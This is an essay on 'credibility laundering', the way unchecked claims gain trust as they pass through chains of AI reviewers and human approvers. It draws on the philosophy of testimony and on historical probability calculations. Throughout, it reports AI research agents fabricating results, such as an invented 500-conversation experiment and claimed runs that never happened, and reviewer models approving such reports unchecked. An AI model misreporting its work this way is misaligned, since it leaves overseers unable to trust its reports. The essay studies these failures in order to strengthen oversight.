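# Credibility Laundering Through Trusted Intermediaries in Human and AI Oversight Chains

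## Chains of vouching and how they lend credit to false claims

People oversee AI systems mostly by reading reports, and more and more of those reports come from other AI systems. One model does the work, a second reviews it, a person approves the review, and other people act on the approval. In a chain of vouching like this, each person, institution or model accepts a claim largely because the previous one did. Newsrooms, courts and laboratories have long depended on such chains, which usually work. Their characteristic failure is credibility laundering, in which a claim that nobody has checked gains credibility as it passes along the chain.

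Suppose a software company wants its customer-service model to stop making up refund rules. It asks a research agent, an AI system that plans and runs experiments by itself, to test a new training method. The experiment crashes before it produces any output, but the agent still writes a four-page report. In it, the agent claims to have tested the method over 500 conversations and found that it cut the share with made-up rules from 12 percent to 4 percent.

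A reviewing model receives only the four-page report, which describes an experiment with 500 conversations that never took place. It treats the experiment as real because the report describes one. It checks that the text and the table give the same percentages and that the conclusion follows from them, finds that both hold, and calls the report sound. The report and the review then go to a manager, who takes "sound" to mean that the reviewer looked at the experiment. She checks that a review exists and that the method fits the budget, and signs. Some weeks later, an analyst at another firm finds the signed summary. He checks her name and the date, assumes that a company confirms a result before signing it, and writes that the company has confirmed a two-thirds reduction. His readers now see the figure backed by a company, a named manager and an outside publication.

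The agent's part in this story is plausible. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine AI agents each wrote one paper on each of fifteen open scientific problems, and a judging model flagged false claims of completed work in 68 of the 135 papers. The most careful agent had 1 flagged paper out of 15, and the least careful had 12. Such totals depend on the judge. When Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, had a different model regrade 30 of the papers for integrity, it passed twice as many. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also describes a coding agent that reported comparison runs it had never made, and *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks although no check had confirmed any of them.

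### A working definition

Credibility laundering happens when a link in the chain adds more credibility to a claim than the checking done there justifies. In the refund case, the reviewing model found the report consistent, which justified believing it slightly more. But the report gained much more credibility than that, because the word "sound" seemed to cover the experiment as well. The manager then signed the report, adding the company's name without checking the result.

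This is only a working definition, since the phrase has no settled technical meaning and several related terms use the same metaphor for other things. NATO's centre for strategic communications (StratCom COE) uses "information laundering" for a process in which a network of intermediaries distorts false information step by step and hides its origin. It studies pro-Kremlin influence in the Nordic and Baltic countries, where someone usually intends the result. In philosophy, Piñeros, in *Acquittal from Knowledge Laundering*, defends a theory of knowledge against the charge that it lets people acquire knowledge improperly by passing it from one to another. Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026), in *LaunderBench*, use "citation laundering" for treating many copies of one weak source as independent confirmation, and they note that another group uses the same term for citing a passage in support of a stronger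 claim than it warrants.

The closest concept is the "semantic laundering" that Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) define in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*. A weakly supported statement passes through a trusted interface and is then treated as an observation, although nobody has observed anything new or drawn any validated inference. They separate how a piece of information arrived from why anyone should believe it. In one of their examples, a second model "validates" the first model's claim and the system files the validation as evidence, which is very nearly the refund case. To prevent this, they would always count a language model's output as weak evidence. That seems too blunt, because a reviewing model that opened the experiment's log and reported that it was empty would have looked at something new. Its report would deserve more weight than a judgment of the prose.

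Laundering differs from ordinary error. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 of the agents' papers and found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers were real numbers attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. Correcting these mistakes requires different tools from correcting invented numbers, but a reviewer who reads only the paper will approve either kind, and in both cases the approval is weaker evidence than it appears. Even a true claim can be laundered. If the refund method happened to work, the analyst's sentence would be right by luck, and the credit it received would still be unearned.

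Laundering also doesn't require anyone to lie. The manager and the analyst are sincere, whether or not the agent is. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) describes a chain of four models that writes financial reports. Boeing's cost of goods sold enters the chain as $71.2 billion, when the correct figure is $63.1 billion. The other three models follow their instructions. The second calculates an 8.3 percent rise from the wrong figure, the third attributes the rise to supply-chain disruption, and the fourth, which reviews the analysis without access to source documents, praises it as well structured.

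Relying on experts is also different, and usually reasonable. Philosophers use "testimony" for anything a listener is told and may base a belief on. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* observes that a great number of our beliefs come from testimony, though philosophers have long disputed what justifies them. The difference here is whether the credit can be traced to work that somebody did. If the reviewing model had rerun the experiment, and the manager had known it, she could have signed without rerunning anything herself.

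It therefore matters a great deal whether an intermediary relays a claim or checks it. Relaying a claim means passing it on as received, while checking it means comparing it with something other than the sender's word. The reviewing model compared the report with itself, and since every figure came from the same sender, agreement among the figures showed only that the agent had kept them consistent. By contrast, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a coordinating agent that was explicitly instructed to double-check the work it assigned to subagents. The paper reports five instances of subagents inventing or misrepresenting results. The coordinating agent caught all five, and none reached the final draft.

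To an outsider, relaying a claim can look identical to checking it. Jiao and colleagues distinguish testimony, which in their narrower usage comes from a source that established the fact directly, from hearsay, which has passed through someone who did not. They note that the words "X told me" fit both. To tell which one they have, readers must know how X came by the claim.

### Overseers and what they take on trust

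Scalable oversight refers to methods by which a weaker overseer, human or model, supervises a more capable AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes two definitions that identify different difficulties. In the 2016 definition, the difficulty is making good use of a limited amount of human oversight when training a model. In the 2022 definition, it is supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs.

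The judge, meaning the person or model that decides whether an answer is correct, often could not have produced the answer. In one pairing from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the judging model could solve an eighth of a set of logic puzzles on its own, while the model it judged could solve five eighths.

A critic is a model that assesses whether another model's answer is right and gives reasons. At best, it provides evidence the judge can check, such as an input on which a program fails. But critics sometimes report faults that don't exist, so a judge who believes the critic without checking is trusting the critic instead of the original model. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only where the judge treated its words as "claims to verify rather than testimony to summarize".

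Debate is a protocol in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge, in the hope that an opponent will expose what the judge would have missed. Researchers compare it with consultancy, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed, as an advocate rather than a neutral adviser. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) explain in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that in some experiments researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They also observe that anyone deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. Most everyday use of AI fits this description. Debate remains a research protocol, and as of October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues knew of no documented case of a leading AI company using such methods in production.

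None of these arrangements lets the overseer check everything, most obviously because there isn't enough time. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that human supervision does not scale easily when an agent works faster than a person can review, and the volume of work is already large. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least three quarters of their new code. Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's research and development work, meaning that Claude did most of a task while a human supervised, corrected and approved. That definition does not require the human to understand what they approve. A manager who knows of a good independent check can sensibly approve work she could not follow, so Bodkin and colleagues go a little far in concluding that approval without comprehension is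 meaningless. The manager in the refund case, however, knew of no such check.

Access is another limit. Alfaqeeh and colleagues point out that people who read an agent's report often never see the code, logs or intermediate files behind it.

Reviewers also need to be able to check the claims they approve. Zhang and colleagues ask how a user can judge an argument that the user could not have produced. They suggest small checks against fixed records, rather than reading the argument carefully or asking the model to explain itself, because an explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer, and a plausible one may mislead. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the schedule has to meet 40 requirements. An organiser who picks one requirement at random and looks it up has at least a 1 in 40 chance of catching a faulty schedule, however persuasive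 the model is, and further checks raise the odds. This works only if there are records to check and the person is able to check them. Otherwise, requiring a human to sign can do harm. *READY or Not* (2026) cites work showing that mandatory human oversight gives false assurance when reviewers cannot do the checking.

### Four questions about any chain

Whether a fabrication passes through a chain of vouching depends on what each intermediary checks, what the next one believes the previous one checked, whether the intermediaries are independent, and whether the original evidence is still available.

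Each link's check has to suit the kind of error it is meant to catch. An obvious automated test for invented numbers is to search the agent's files for each number in a report. This test would have stopped the refund report, because its figures appear nowhere in the files. But on the papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues studied, it would accept 87 to 95 percent of the misattributed numbers, because those numbers do appear in the files, though in the wrong place.

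Beliefs about earlier checks can easily be wrong, even inside one system. Jiao and colleagues built 100 sets of web pages about fictional subjects, each set resting on a single weak source, and asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to label how well founded the claim was. It recognised 97 of the 100 as weak. But when the step that wrote the final answer saw only GPT-4o's prose briefing, which had lost that judgment, 76 of the 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching the label to the briefing cut that number to 3. But labels can also mislead. When the researchers took labels from a deliberately poor labeller, the answering models relayed its mistakes, presenting the claim as established in 159 of the 164 cases where the label was wrong.

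A second opinion is valuable because it is independent. *LaunderBench* opens with an example in which many pages date the fictional Veramoor to 1204, and one model answers that the date is "widely documented". Every page traces back to one anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. Someone who tried to confirm the refund result would likewise find a report, a review, a signed summary and an article, all based on one crashed experiment. Even models given different documents may make the same mistakes, particularly if they are copies of one model.

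The original evidence can make up for much of this while it is still accessible. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, had an automated auditor look for methodological faults, such as selective reporting, in research by AI systems. It was right 51 percent of the time when it read only the final paper, which is about chance, and 74 percent of the time when it also had the logs and code. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives 53.7 and 81.5 percent for the audit, perhaps from a later version. The gap is wide either way, though even the better-informed auditor made many mistakes. In the refund case, a crash log stays on the company's server until a routine clean-up deletes it. Until then, the manager could have settled the matter in a few minutes by checking the log, and the analyst could at least have asked her to, but once the log is deleted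 her signature is the best evidence anyone has.

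## What a listener gains by believing a trusted speaker

Once the crash log in the refund case is gone, anyone who wants to know whether the method worked must rely on what other people say. Philosophers have long argued about what a listener gains by believing a speaker, usually using small invented cases, and their theories conflict on how to judge a listener who believes a fabrication in good faith.

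The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a case from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Wilma has known Fred for a long time and knows that he is reliable. Fred tells her that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day. He made this up, which he has never done before, and nothing in his manner gives him away. In Goldberg's version, Barney happens to have been there. Suppose instead that Barney went fishing, and that Wilma repeats the story in good faith to Betty, who repeats it in good faith to Barney's employer, who pays him for the day.

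Barney wasn't at the conference, so none of the three listeners can know that he was. But they may still be justified in believing it, which means roughly that they have good enough grounds, because a person can have good grounds for believing something false.

### Needing reasons and having a right

David Hume held that we rely on testimony only because we have observed that reports usually match the facts. His successors are called reductionists because they think justification from testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference. For example, Wilma hears Fred make a claim, remembers his record and infers that he is probably right. On this view, a listener needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons cannot ultimately rest on more testimony. She must also have no unanswered reason to doubt the claim or its source.

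Wilma meets these conditions. Betty does too if she has found Wilma's reports accurate in the past, and so does the employer if he has found Betty's accurate. A reductionist can therefore call all three justified but wrong. But local reductionists want reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion, including on this kind of subject. An employer who knows only that Betty pays her debts has no such reasons. Neither does the manager in the refund case. Even an excellent record of spotting inconsistent figures would not give her a reason to trust her reviewing model about whether an experiment took place.

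Global reductionists say a listener needs reasons to think that testimony in general is reliable, and critics reply that nobody could get them. To confirm that Alice tells the truth, a listener may have to ask Bill, and to confirm Bill, she may have to ask Carly. This chain either leads back to Alice or never ends. Nobody has time to check enough of history, medicine and biology in person, either. Local reductionists largely escape this objection, because someone whose friend reports getting a puppy can go and see it.

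Young children are a problem for both versions. A three-year-old seems justified in believing her parents, but she hasn't lived long enough to have checked their record. Adults sometimes lack a record too, as when a traveller in a new country asks a stranger the way to a hotel. Some reductionists answer that the traveller can reason from the setting even if he knows nothing about the stranger. Elizabeth Fricker, a leading reductionist, has proposed requiring positive reasons of adults but not of small children. That exception matters little for oversight, since the people who sign things are adults. A more difficult objection comes from psychological research suggesting that people are bad at noticing when a speaker is lying or mistaken, although other researchers dispute it. If the findings hold, a listener's impression that a speaker is honest is weak evidence, and she should rely on his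 record instead.

Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, argued that if trust came from experience, it would grow as experience grew. In fact, he said, trust is strongest in childhood, and experience restrains it. Non-reductionists follow him in holding that a listener has a right to believe what she is told unless she has an unanswered reason to doubt it. She doesn't need to establish first that the speaker is reliable.

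The standard objection to non-reductionism is that it licenses gullibility. It would seem to justify believing an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, someone finds a notebook that aliens have dropped, apparently written in English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report, but also no reason to think that the aliens mean by these words what we do, or that they aren't joking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Some non-reductionists accept the result and say that excessive suspicion is a vice too. Another reply compares testimony with sight. A person who wakes in an unfamiliar place and looks through what appears to be a window may believe what she sees without first proving that the window isn't a screen, so it is unclear why words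 should need more backing. Goldberg and David Henderson add that non-reductionists can require listeners to stay alert for signs of untrustworthiness. Fricker disagrees, though the dispute may be partly about what counts as non-reductionism.

By the non-reductionist test, everyone who believed Fred's story was justified, since none of them had any reason to doubt it. The test is rather too easy to pass in a chain, because it permits belief more readily the further a claim travels from whatever would have raised doubts. Alertness helps only if the warning signs reach the listener. If Wilma had noticed Fred hesitate and decided to ignore it, she would have had a possible defeater, but Betty, who never saw Fred's face, would have heard only the story. The prose briefings in the experiment by Jiao and colleagues lost the warning about a weak source in much the same way.

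### Whether somebody in the chain has to know

In *Counterexamples to Testimonial Transmission*, Graham and Bachman (2019) separate two principles within the natural idea that testimony passes knowledge from one person to the next. According to sufficiency, if a speaker knows something and the listener believes her, then in normal conditions the listener comes to know it too. According to necessity, a listener cannot come to know something by believing a speaker who doesn't know it. They compare necessity to being broke and relying on a friend to pay the bar tab, which fails if the friend is broke too.

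Necessity explains what seems wrong in Goldberg's original case, where Barney really was at the conference. Wilma's belief is true and she took reasonable care, but she doesn't know where Barney was because Fred didn't know either. If the refund method happened to work, the analyst who wrote about it would be in the same position.

Lackey argues that speakers can pass on knowledge they don't have themselves. Her best-known example is Stella, a devout creationist teacher who thinks she has a duty to teach what the evidence supports. After consulting reliable sources, Stella tells her class that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, because knowledge requires belief. Her pupils believe it and apparently come to know it from her.

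Several philosophers reply that the biologists behind Stella's sources had the knowledge, so it only skipped a link in the chain. In *On Testimony and Transmission*, Carter and Nickel discuss a revised principle that requires the first speaker in the chain to know the claim in some way that doesn't depend on testimony. Peter Graham answers with a case in which a creationist teacher finds a fossil on a field trip, correctly works out what it shows, and tells his class that the extinct creature once lived there. The teacher doesn't believe it himself, so the children are the first people to know it.

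Carter and Nickel think someone could object that this teacher isn't a practising scientist, so they construct a stricter case. Three devout, well-funded physicists expect to show that a certain particle doesn't appear, because its existence would count heavily against a tenet of their religion. One observes the particle and submits a paper to *Nature*, which publishes it after the other two, as referees, repeat the experiment and confirm the result. None of the three believes it. Stella, now teaching an optional physics course and free to choose her material, presents the finding to her students without believing it either. Her students come to know that the particle exists, although nobody before them knew it. Tyler Burge, who once defended the stricter principle, has suggested that in such cases the chain holds the knowledge collectively. Carter and Nickel worry that this is dogmatic.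 An instrument that displays its readings in words can give its users knowledge without anyone having to say that the instrument knows anything.

In Lackey's other famous case, the speaker believes what she says but shouldn't. A neurosurgeon tells Millicent that implants are disrupting her vision, although her eyes are working perfectly. She believes him but goes on trusting her eyes, and after leaving his office she sees a badger in a field. She tells her friend Bradley about the badger. The surgeon's warning is a defeater, so Millicent doesn't know that there was a badger, but Bradley, who has never heard the warning and has good reason to trust her, seems to know it.

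In all these cases someone observed the evidence directly. The physicists observed the particle, the teacher examined the fossil and Millicent saw the badger. In *Testimony, Transmission, and Safety*, Horvath (2008) therefore considers a weaker principle, that someone in the chain must have had access to a reliable source other than testimony, whether or not that person believed what it showed. He gives a counterexample to this principle too, in which a cosmic accident makes a man say aloud that audible sound waves occur, and saying it makes it true. He concedes that this case leaves our ordinary intuitions about testimony largely intact, and an overseer can safely ignore it.

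Fred's chain fails Horvath's weaker principle, since nobody in it looked for Barney. Comparing it with Stella's case shows that a speaker's sincerity is a poor guide to what they pass on. Stella disbelieves her own lesson, but her pupils still end up with beliefs that trace back to fossils or a detector. Fred invented everything Wilma tells Betty, even though Wilma believes it. Even mechanical relaying can be harmless. In another of Carter and Nickel's examples, a man with laryngitis has his eight-year-old son phone the internet provider and repeat the instructions for fixing the router. The boy doesn't understand them, but the father gets his connection back. The father knows that his son is only repeating what the provider says, so he doesn't assume the boy has checked it. The analyst in the refund case, by contrast, assumed that the manager had checked what he or she passed on.

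In one counterexample to the sufficiency principle, Jill has seen an orca and tells Phil so. But she wants to promote a whale-watching business and would have reported an orca whether or not she had seen one. Lackey concludes that Phil doesn't come to know about the orca, even though Jill knows and is telling the truth. A reviewing model that would call any consistent report "sound" has a similar defect. If the experiment took place, "sound" is accurate, but the manager would have read the same word if it hadn't.

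In *Testimonial Authority and Knowledge Transmission*, Jäger and Shackel (2025) consider the debate over Lackey's cases unsettled and reject both principles on other grounds. They argue that whether a listener comes to know a claim depends partly on how probable she thought it beforehand. A sceptical listener may remain too doubtful to know what a knowledgeable speaker tells her, while one who was already nearly convinced may need only a little more support, even from a speaker who doesn't quite know the claim.

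### What a fabrication leaves to inherit

According to the inheritance view, a speaker's evidence literally passes to the listener. If a friend standing in front of a food truck reports a long queue, the listener's belief rests on what the friend sees, even though the listener can't see it. Fred has no evidence about Barney, so Wilma inherits none, and neither do Betty and the employer. On this view, the three of them have no testimonial justification at all, however sensible they have been.

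Millicent's badger is a problem for this view as well, since Bradley seems justified in his belief even though Millicent's total evidence didn't justify hers. In another difficult case, two detectives each report that exactly one person robbed a restaurant. One has excellent evidence that Steph did it alone, the other that Seth did, and neither mentions a name. A listener seems justified in believing that there was one thief, but if she inherited both bodies of evidence, they would conflict. I find this example more persuasive as a warning about summaries than as an objection, because a listener who heard the detectives' grounds would discover that at least one of them had gone badly wrong.

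Reliabilists say that justification depends on how reliably a belief was formed, and some of them, including Goldberg, count what happens in the speaker as part of that process. In his two versions of the Wilma case, Wilma listens equally well whether Fred speaks from knowledge or makes the story up, yet she seems to know only when he speaks from knowledge. Goldberg concludes that the difference must lie partly in Fred. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Anti-Individualism*, a review of one of his books, lists three requirements for knowledge from testimony: the speaker must be reliable, and the listener must reliably understand what the speaker says and be able to pick out reliable speakers. Lackey's own theory requires a reliable speaker and a listener with at least modest reasons for trust.

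Critics object to making a listener's justification depend so heavily on facts the listener can't see. Suppose Rebecca, who is reliable, reports on one motorway and Umar, who isn't, reports on another, and a driver has no reason to trust one more than the other. It sounds odd to say that the driver is justified in believing Rebecca but not Umar. Wilma could make the same complaint, because with the information she had, she couldn't tell Fred's one invention from his many honest reports.

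If justification depends only on the listener's side, the later believers are justified but wrong. Reductionists say this of anyone who had suitable reasons, and those who defend a bare right to believe say it of anyone who had no cause for doubt. The later believers are not justified under the inheritance view, or under versions of reliabilism that also consider the speaker. Non-reductionists can take either position, because several of them, including Burge, also defend inheritance. I suspect much of the disagreement comes from using "justified" for two different judgments. Betty was not careless, which is relevant to whether anyone should blame her. But an employer deciding whether to pay Barney needs to know that nothing supported her belief.

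### Who has to answer

Some philosophers think a listener gains more than evidence from being told something. On the assurance view, the speaker invites trust and takes responsibility for being right, and this assurance is part of what justifies the listener's belief. Lackey objects with the example of an eavesdropper. If Evelyn overhears a friend telling someone else that the ice cream shop is open, the friend has not assured her of anything, yet she has exactly as much reason to believe it as the person he was speaking to.

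Benjamin McMyler defends a relative of this view in a book that Hinchman reviews with some sympathy in *Testimony, Trust, and Authority*. McMyler holds that a speaker must be sincere, competent and reliable before her word gives anyone a reason to believe. Fred is not sincere. Wilma is sincere when she speaks to Betty, but she is in no position to vouch for Barney's whereabouts, so her word gives Betty no reason either. Hinchman objects that the reliability condition alone then connects the belief to the truth, with no contribution from the relationship between speaker and listener. The same objection applies to a signature on a report. It shows that someone has accepted responsibility, which may make her more careful, but it supports the result only as far as she was in a position to know.

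Responsibility does give the listener a right to refer challenges back to the speaker. Boyd (2022), in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces*, gives the example of someone who repeats a baseball score he heard from a friend. If a third person questions the score, he may tell them to take it up with the friend. Goldberg argues that this right comes from relying on a rational being, whom we may expect to have met her responsibilities as a source of information, and that reductionists can accept the right as readily as anyone else. Baker and Clark (2017), in *Epistemic buck-passing and the interpersonal view of testimony*, answer that the right has a stronger version, which favours the non-reductionists.

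If an accountant questioned the payment in Fred's chain, the employer would refer the accountant to Betty, Betty would refer them to Wilma, and Wilma would refer them to Fred. Each is entitled to pass the challenge on, but it ends with Fred, the one person who can't answer it. On McMyler's theory, however, an insincere speaker only pretends to take on responsibility, which implies that Wilma had no right to refer anyone to Fred. Hinchman finds this implausible, and he seems right, because a liar who can't answer a challenge is still obliged to, just as a debtor with no money still owes the debt.

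It is also unclear who acquires the right. McMyler (2013), in *The epistemic significance of address*, reserves it for the people the speaker addressed. The analyst in the refund case only found the signed summary, so on this view he has to defend the figure himself. Others hold that anyone who receives an assertion acquires the right. Boyd argues that on social media, where readers often believe a post because many users have endorsed it, those users share the responsibility, though the original poster still bears most of it. If the same holds for formal approvals, the manager can't meet her responsibility by pointing to the review, because readers also relied on her endorsement.

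A chain that begins with an AI agent has a further problem. In explaining the right, Goldberg distinguishes rational beings from instruments, which supply information but have no responsibilities. A driver can refer a challenge to his mechanic but not to his fuel gauge. If today's models are instruments too, a challenge passed back along the refund chain has to stop at the manager, the last person before the machines. If the models are treated as rational agents, the challenge can be passed further back, but the agent that wrote the report would still have no experiment to cite.

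In practice, people who are challenged on a claim often say that someone else can answer for it, and everyone treats the question as closed without asking that person. A right to refer challenges back exposes a fabrication only if somebody follows the referrals to the end.

### Depending on people one cannot check

Following every referral would defeat the purpose of trusting anyone. According to *What is Transmission?* (Greco, 2015), trusting a speaker is supposed to relieve the listener of the usual burdens of finding out for oneself, which allows a division of labour. A patient who hears from his doctor that his lab results are negative doesn't have to run the tests. Greco adds that not every speaker provides this relief. A customer who hears from a used-car salesman that a car has never been in an accident still has to check, even if the salesman knows it and is telling the truth, and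 so does a personnel director whose job applicant claims relevant experience. I think an agent reporting on the success of its own experiment is more like the applicant than the doctor.

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argues that a layman can rationally believe something because he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if the layman cannot conduct the expert's inquiry, judge it or understand it. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs, so Hardwig thinks it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. He applies this to researchers too, who are laymen outside their own specialities, and argues that science and scholarship cannot do without the relationship between expert and layman.

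Checking one expert by asking another lengthens the chain. The layman then has good reasons to believe that a second expert has good reasons to believe that the first one has good reasons. Hardwig doesn't object to this, but he denies that it frees the layman from dependence or that the layman's reasons are evidence for the claim itself, because learning of the expert's evidence doesn't strengthen the case for the claim. Many people would say that a reliable expert's word is a kind of evidence. Hardwig anticipates this objection and says that most of his argument needs only the weaker point that the layman's reasons depend on the expert's. That dependence is enough to show why readers are wrong to count the reviewer, the manager and the analyst as separate support for the refund figure.

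Hardwig writes that a sound chain of appeals "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence". By this standard, the chain was unsound even though each of Fred's listeners may have been rational. The employer had good reasons to trust Betty, Betty had good reasons to trust Wilma, and Wilma had good reasons to think that Fred knew where Barney was. Only that last judgment was wrong, and the employer was too far removed from Fred to see the error.

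Hardwig defines an expert by sustained and relevant inquiry rather than by being right, because outsiders often can't tell who is right. They can often find out who has done the inquiry, though he admits that this is sometimes hard. Even if the manager couldn't judge a training method, she was able to ask whether the 500 conversations existed.

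## How much belief a chain of reports deserves

By Hardwig's standard, a chain is sound if it ends with someone who has the evidence. A reader at the far end often can't find out whether it does, but she still has to decide how strongly to believe the claim. Several writers between 1690 and the early nineteenth century tried to calculate how strong that belief should be. Some of their calculations were wrong, but the corrected versions can be used to measure how much unearned credit a claim has gained.

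### Locke's rule and Hume's copyists

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), Locke cited a rule of English courts, which accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but refused a copy of that copy, however credible the witnesses. Locke thought the same caution should apply to testimony in general. A credible man who vouches for what he knows gives good proof, an equally credible man who repeats him gives weaker proof, and a third who repeats the second gives weaker proof still.

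Locke complained that many people treated an opinion as certain because many writers had repeated it, one after another, even though a sensible contemporary of its first author would have doubted it. He held that "no probability can rise higher than its first original." If a fact rests on a single witness, hundreds of later citations don't make it more probable. They may even weaken it, because people misquote each other out of passion, interest or carelessness.

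This rule seems to threaten all knowledge of the distant past. In *Of unphilosophical probability*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume pointed out that any fact of ancient history has reached us by word of mouth through many people and then through a long series of copies. If each step weakened the evidence a little, the evidence for Julius Caesar would eventually run out, yet it seems absurd that our descendants will ever doubt he existed. Hume conceded that no history could survive if every link were merely probable. He replied that the links between editions are all of one kind and all depend on the fidelity of printers and copyists, so a mind that has accepted one of them passes easily over the rest. UC Davis' *Notes on Hume's Treatise* summarises his point as saying that belief has no reason to diminish when the steps are identical.

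That can't be right as arithmetic, because twenty identical small losses are still twenty losses. Hume was mainly explaining how people keep their confidence over a long chain, not whether they should. But his reply contains the good idea that doubts accumulate along a chain only when each link can fail separately. Suppose a reader is 90 percent sure that printers as a trade copy faithfully, and thinks their books are worthless if they don't. Her doubt is about the trade as a whole, so it lowers her confidence by 10 percent only once, however many editions there have been.

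Faithful copying would not have helped if the first historian had invented Caesar. The printers would then have delivered the invention intact.

### Hooper's and Laplace's sums

In 1699 the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* printed *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, an anonymous paper that scholars now attribute to George Hooper, Bishop of Bath and Wells. The paper measures the credibility of a report by how much money the report is worth to the person who hears it. If someone tells you that you will receive £1,200, and you would pay up to a sixth of that to insure against the news being false, the news is worth £1,000 to you and the reporter has given you 5/6 of certainty. If he heard the news from another equally credible man, it is worth only 5/6 of £1,000, or about £833.

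The certainty of a report is therefore the product of the credibilities of the reporters who passed it on. Hooper noticed that this is the same calculation as discounting a future payment. A reporter with a credibility of 100/106 reduces the certainty of a report by the same proportion as a year's delay at 6 percent interest reduces the present value of a payment. At that rate, a payment due in twelve years is worth about half its face value today, so a report passed through twelve such reporters keeps about half its certainty.

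Hooper used a different rule for witnesses who report side by side. If the first witness has a credibility of 5/6, that witness's report falls 1/6 short of certainty. A second witness of equal credibility supplies 5/6 of the missing part, so the two together give 35/36. Combining the two rules, Hooper calculated that ten separate lines of oral tradition, each reduced to a credibility of one half, would jointly give 1023/1024.

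Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), imagined twenty witnesses passing a story along, each with a reliability of 9/10. Multiplying the twenty reliabilities gives the story a probability of less than 1/8. He compared the loss to the dimming of an object seen through several panes of glass, and he thought that many historical events considered certain would become at least doubtful if historians made this calculation.

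Nine-tenths to the twentieth power is the chance that nobody in the chain made a mistake. The chance that the story is true is different, because it also depends on how likely the story was beforehand and how often people would tell it if it were false. In a later chapter, Laplace describes an urn that holds 999 black balls and one white one. A witness who is truthful nine times in ten reports that the white ball was drawn. In 10,000 such draws, the white ball would come out about ten times, and he would report it nine of those times. He would also falsely report a white ball about 999 times. So only about 9 of his 1,008 reports of a white ball would be true, or less than 1 percent.

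This reasoning follows Bayes's rule. In *Hume's Abject Failure*, Earman argues that nobody can assess testimony properly without it, and that Hume largely ignored the tools that Thomas Bayes and Richard Price were developing in his time.

Bayes's rule also corrects Hooper's figure for two witnesses. His 35/36, or about 97 percent, is the chance before they speak that at least one of them will be right. Once they have given the same answer to a yes-or-no question, either both are right (25 chances in 36) or both are wrong (1 in 36). If yes and no were equally likely at the start and the witnesses err independently, the odds that they are right are 25 to 1, or about 96 percent. Hooper's figure is close in this case, but his rule can be far off. If ten people each answer by tossing a coin and happen to agree, their agreement is no evidence for the answer, yet the rule gives a 1023/1024 chance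 that it is right.

Agreement between witnesses is stronger evidence when there are more ways to be wrong. In another of Laplace's examples, two witnesses with reliabilities of 9/10 and 7/10 both say that number 2 came out of an urn. If the urn held two numbers, the probability that they are right is 21/22. If it held a hundred, the probability is 2079/2080, because two liars who haven't conspired would rarely choose the same false number.

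### What relaying preserves

The simplest chain passes along a yes or a no. Let p be the chance that a link correctly relays the answer it received, and suppose each link is symmetric, meaning that it is as likely to turn a yes into a no as a no into a yes. After two links, the last answer matches the original if both links relayed it correctly or both reversed it. With p at 0.9, the chance of a match is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, slightly more than the 0.81 given by Hooper's multiplication.

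Each further link multiplies the margin over a coin toss by 2p − 1. At the start the answer matches itself with certainty, which is a margin of one half, so after n links the chance that the last report matches the original is:

(1 + (2p − 1)^n) / 2

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) uses the same model for yes-or-no messages between AI agents and defines a message's reliability as 2p − 1.

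For Laplace's twenty witnesses, the formula gives 50.6 percent, while his own product gives 12.2 percent. The product counts only the chains in which no witness made an error. But when there are only two possible answers, a report garbled along the way is still right about half the time. When the number of possible answers is unlimited, a garbled report is almost never right, so the product is correct.

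Laplace knew this. His later chapter on testimony describes a rule for a number drawn from an urn, which for N equally likely numbers, and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, comes to:

1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × (p − (1 − p)/(N − 1))^n

With N equal to 2, this reduces to the yes-or-no formula. After a chain of twenty witnesses, each reliable with probability 9/10, the report has an 18.5 percent chance of being true if the urn holds ten numbers, and 12.8 percent if it holds a hundred. As the chain grows, this probability approaches 1/N, its value before anybody spoke. A long chain of careless reporters therefore leaves the listener almost where she started, and gives her no reason to think the story false.

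These formulas measure whether the last report matches the first, which may itself be wrong. If p is 1, the two are certain to match however long the chain is, so a fabrication in the first report reaches the end unchanged. AI agents can come fairly close to this. Zeng (2026) found in *Faithful, Not Corrective* that a planted false name usually survived further handoffs.

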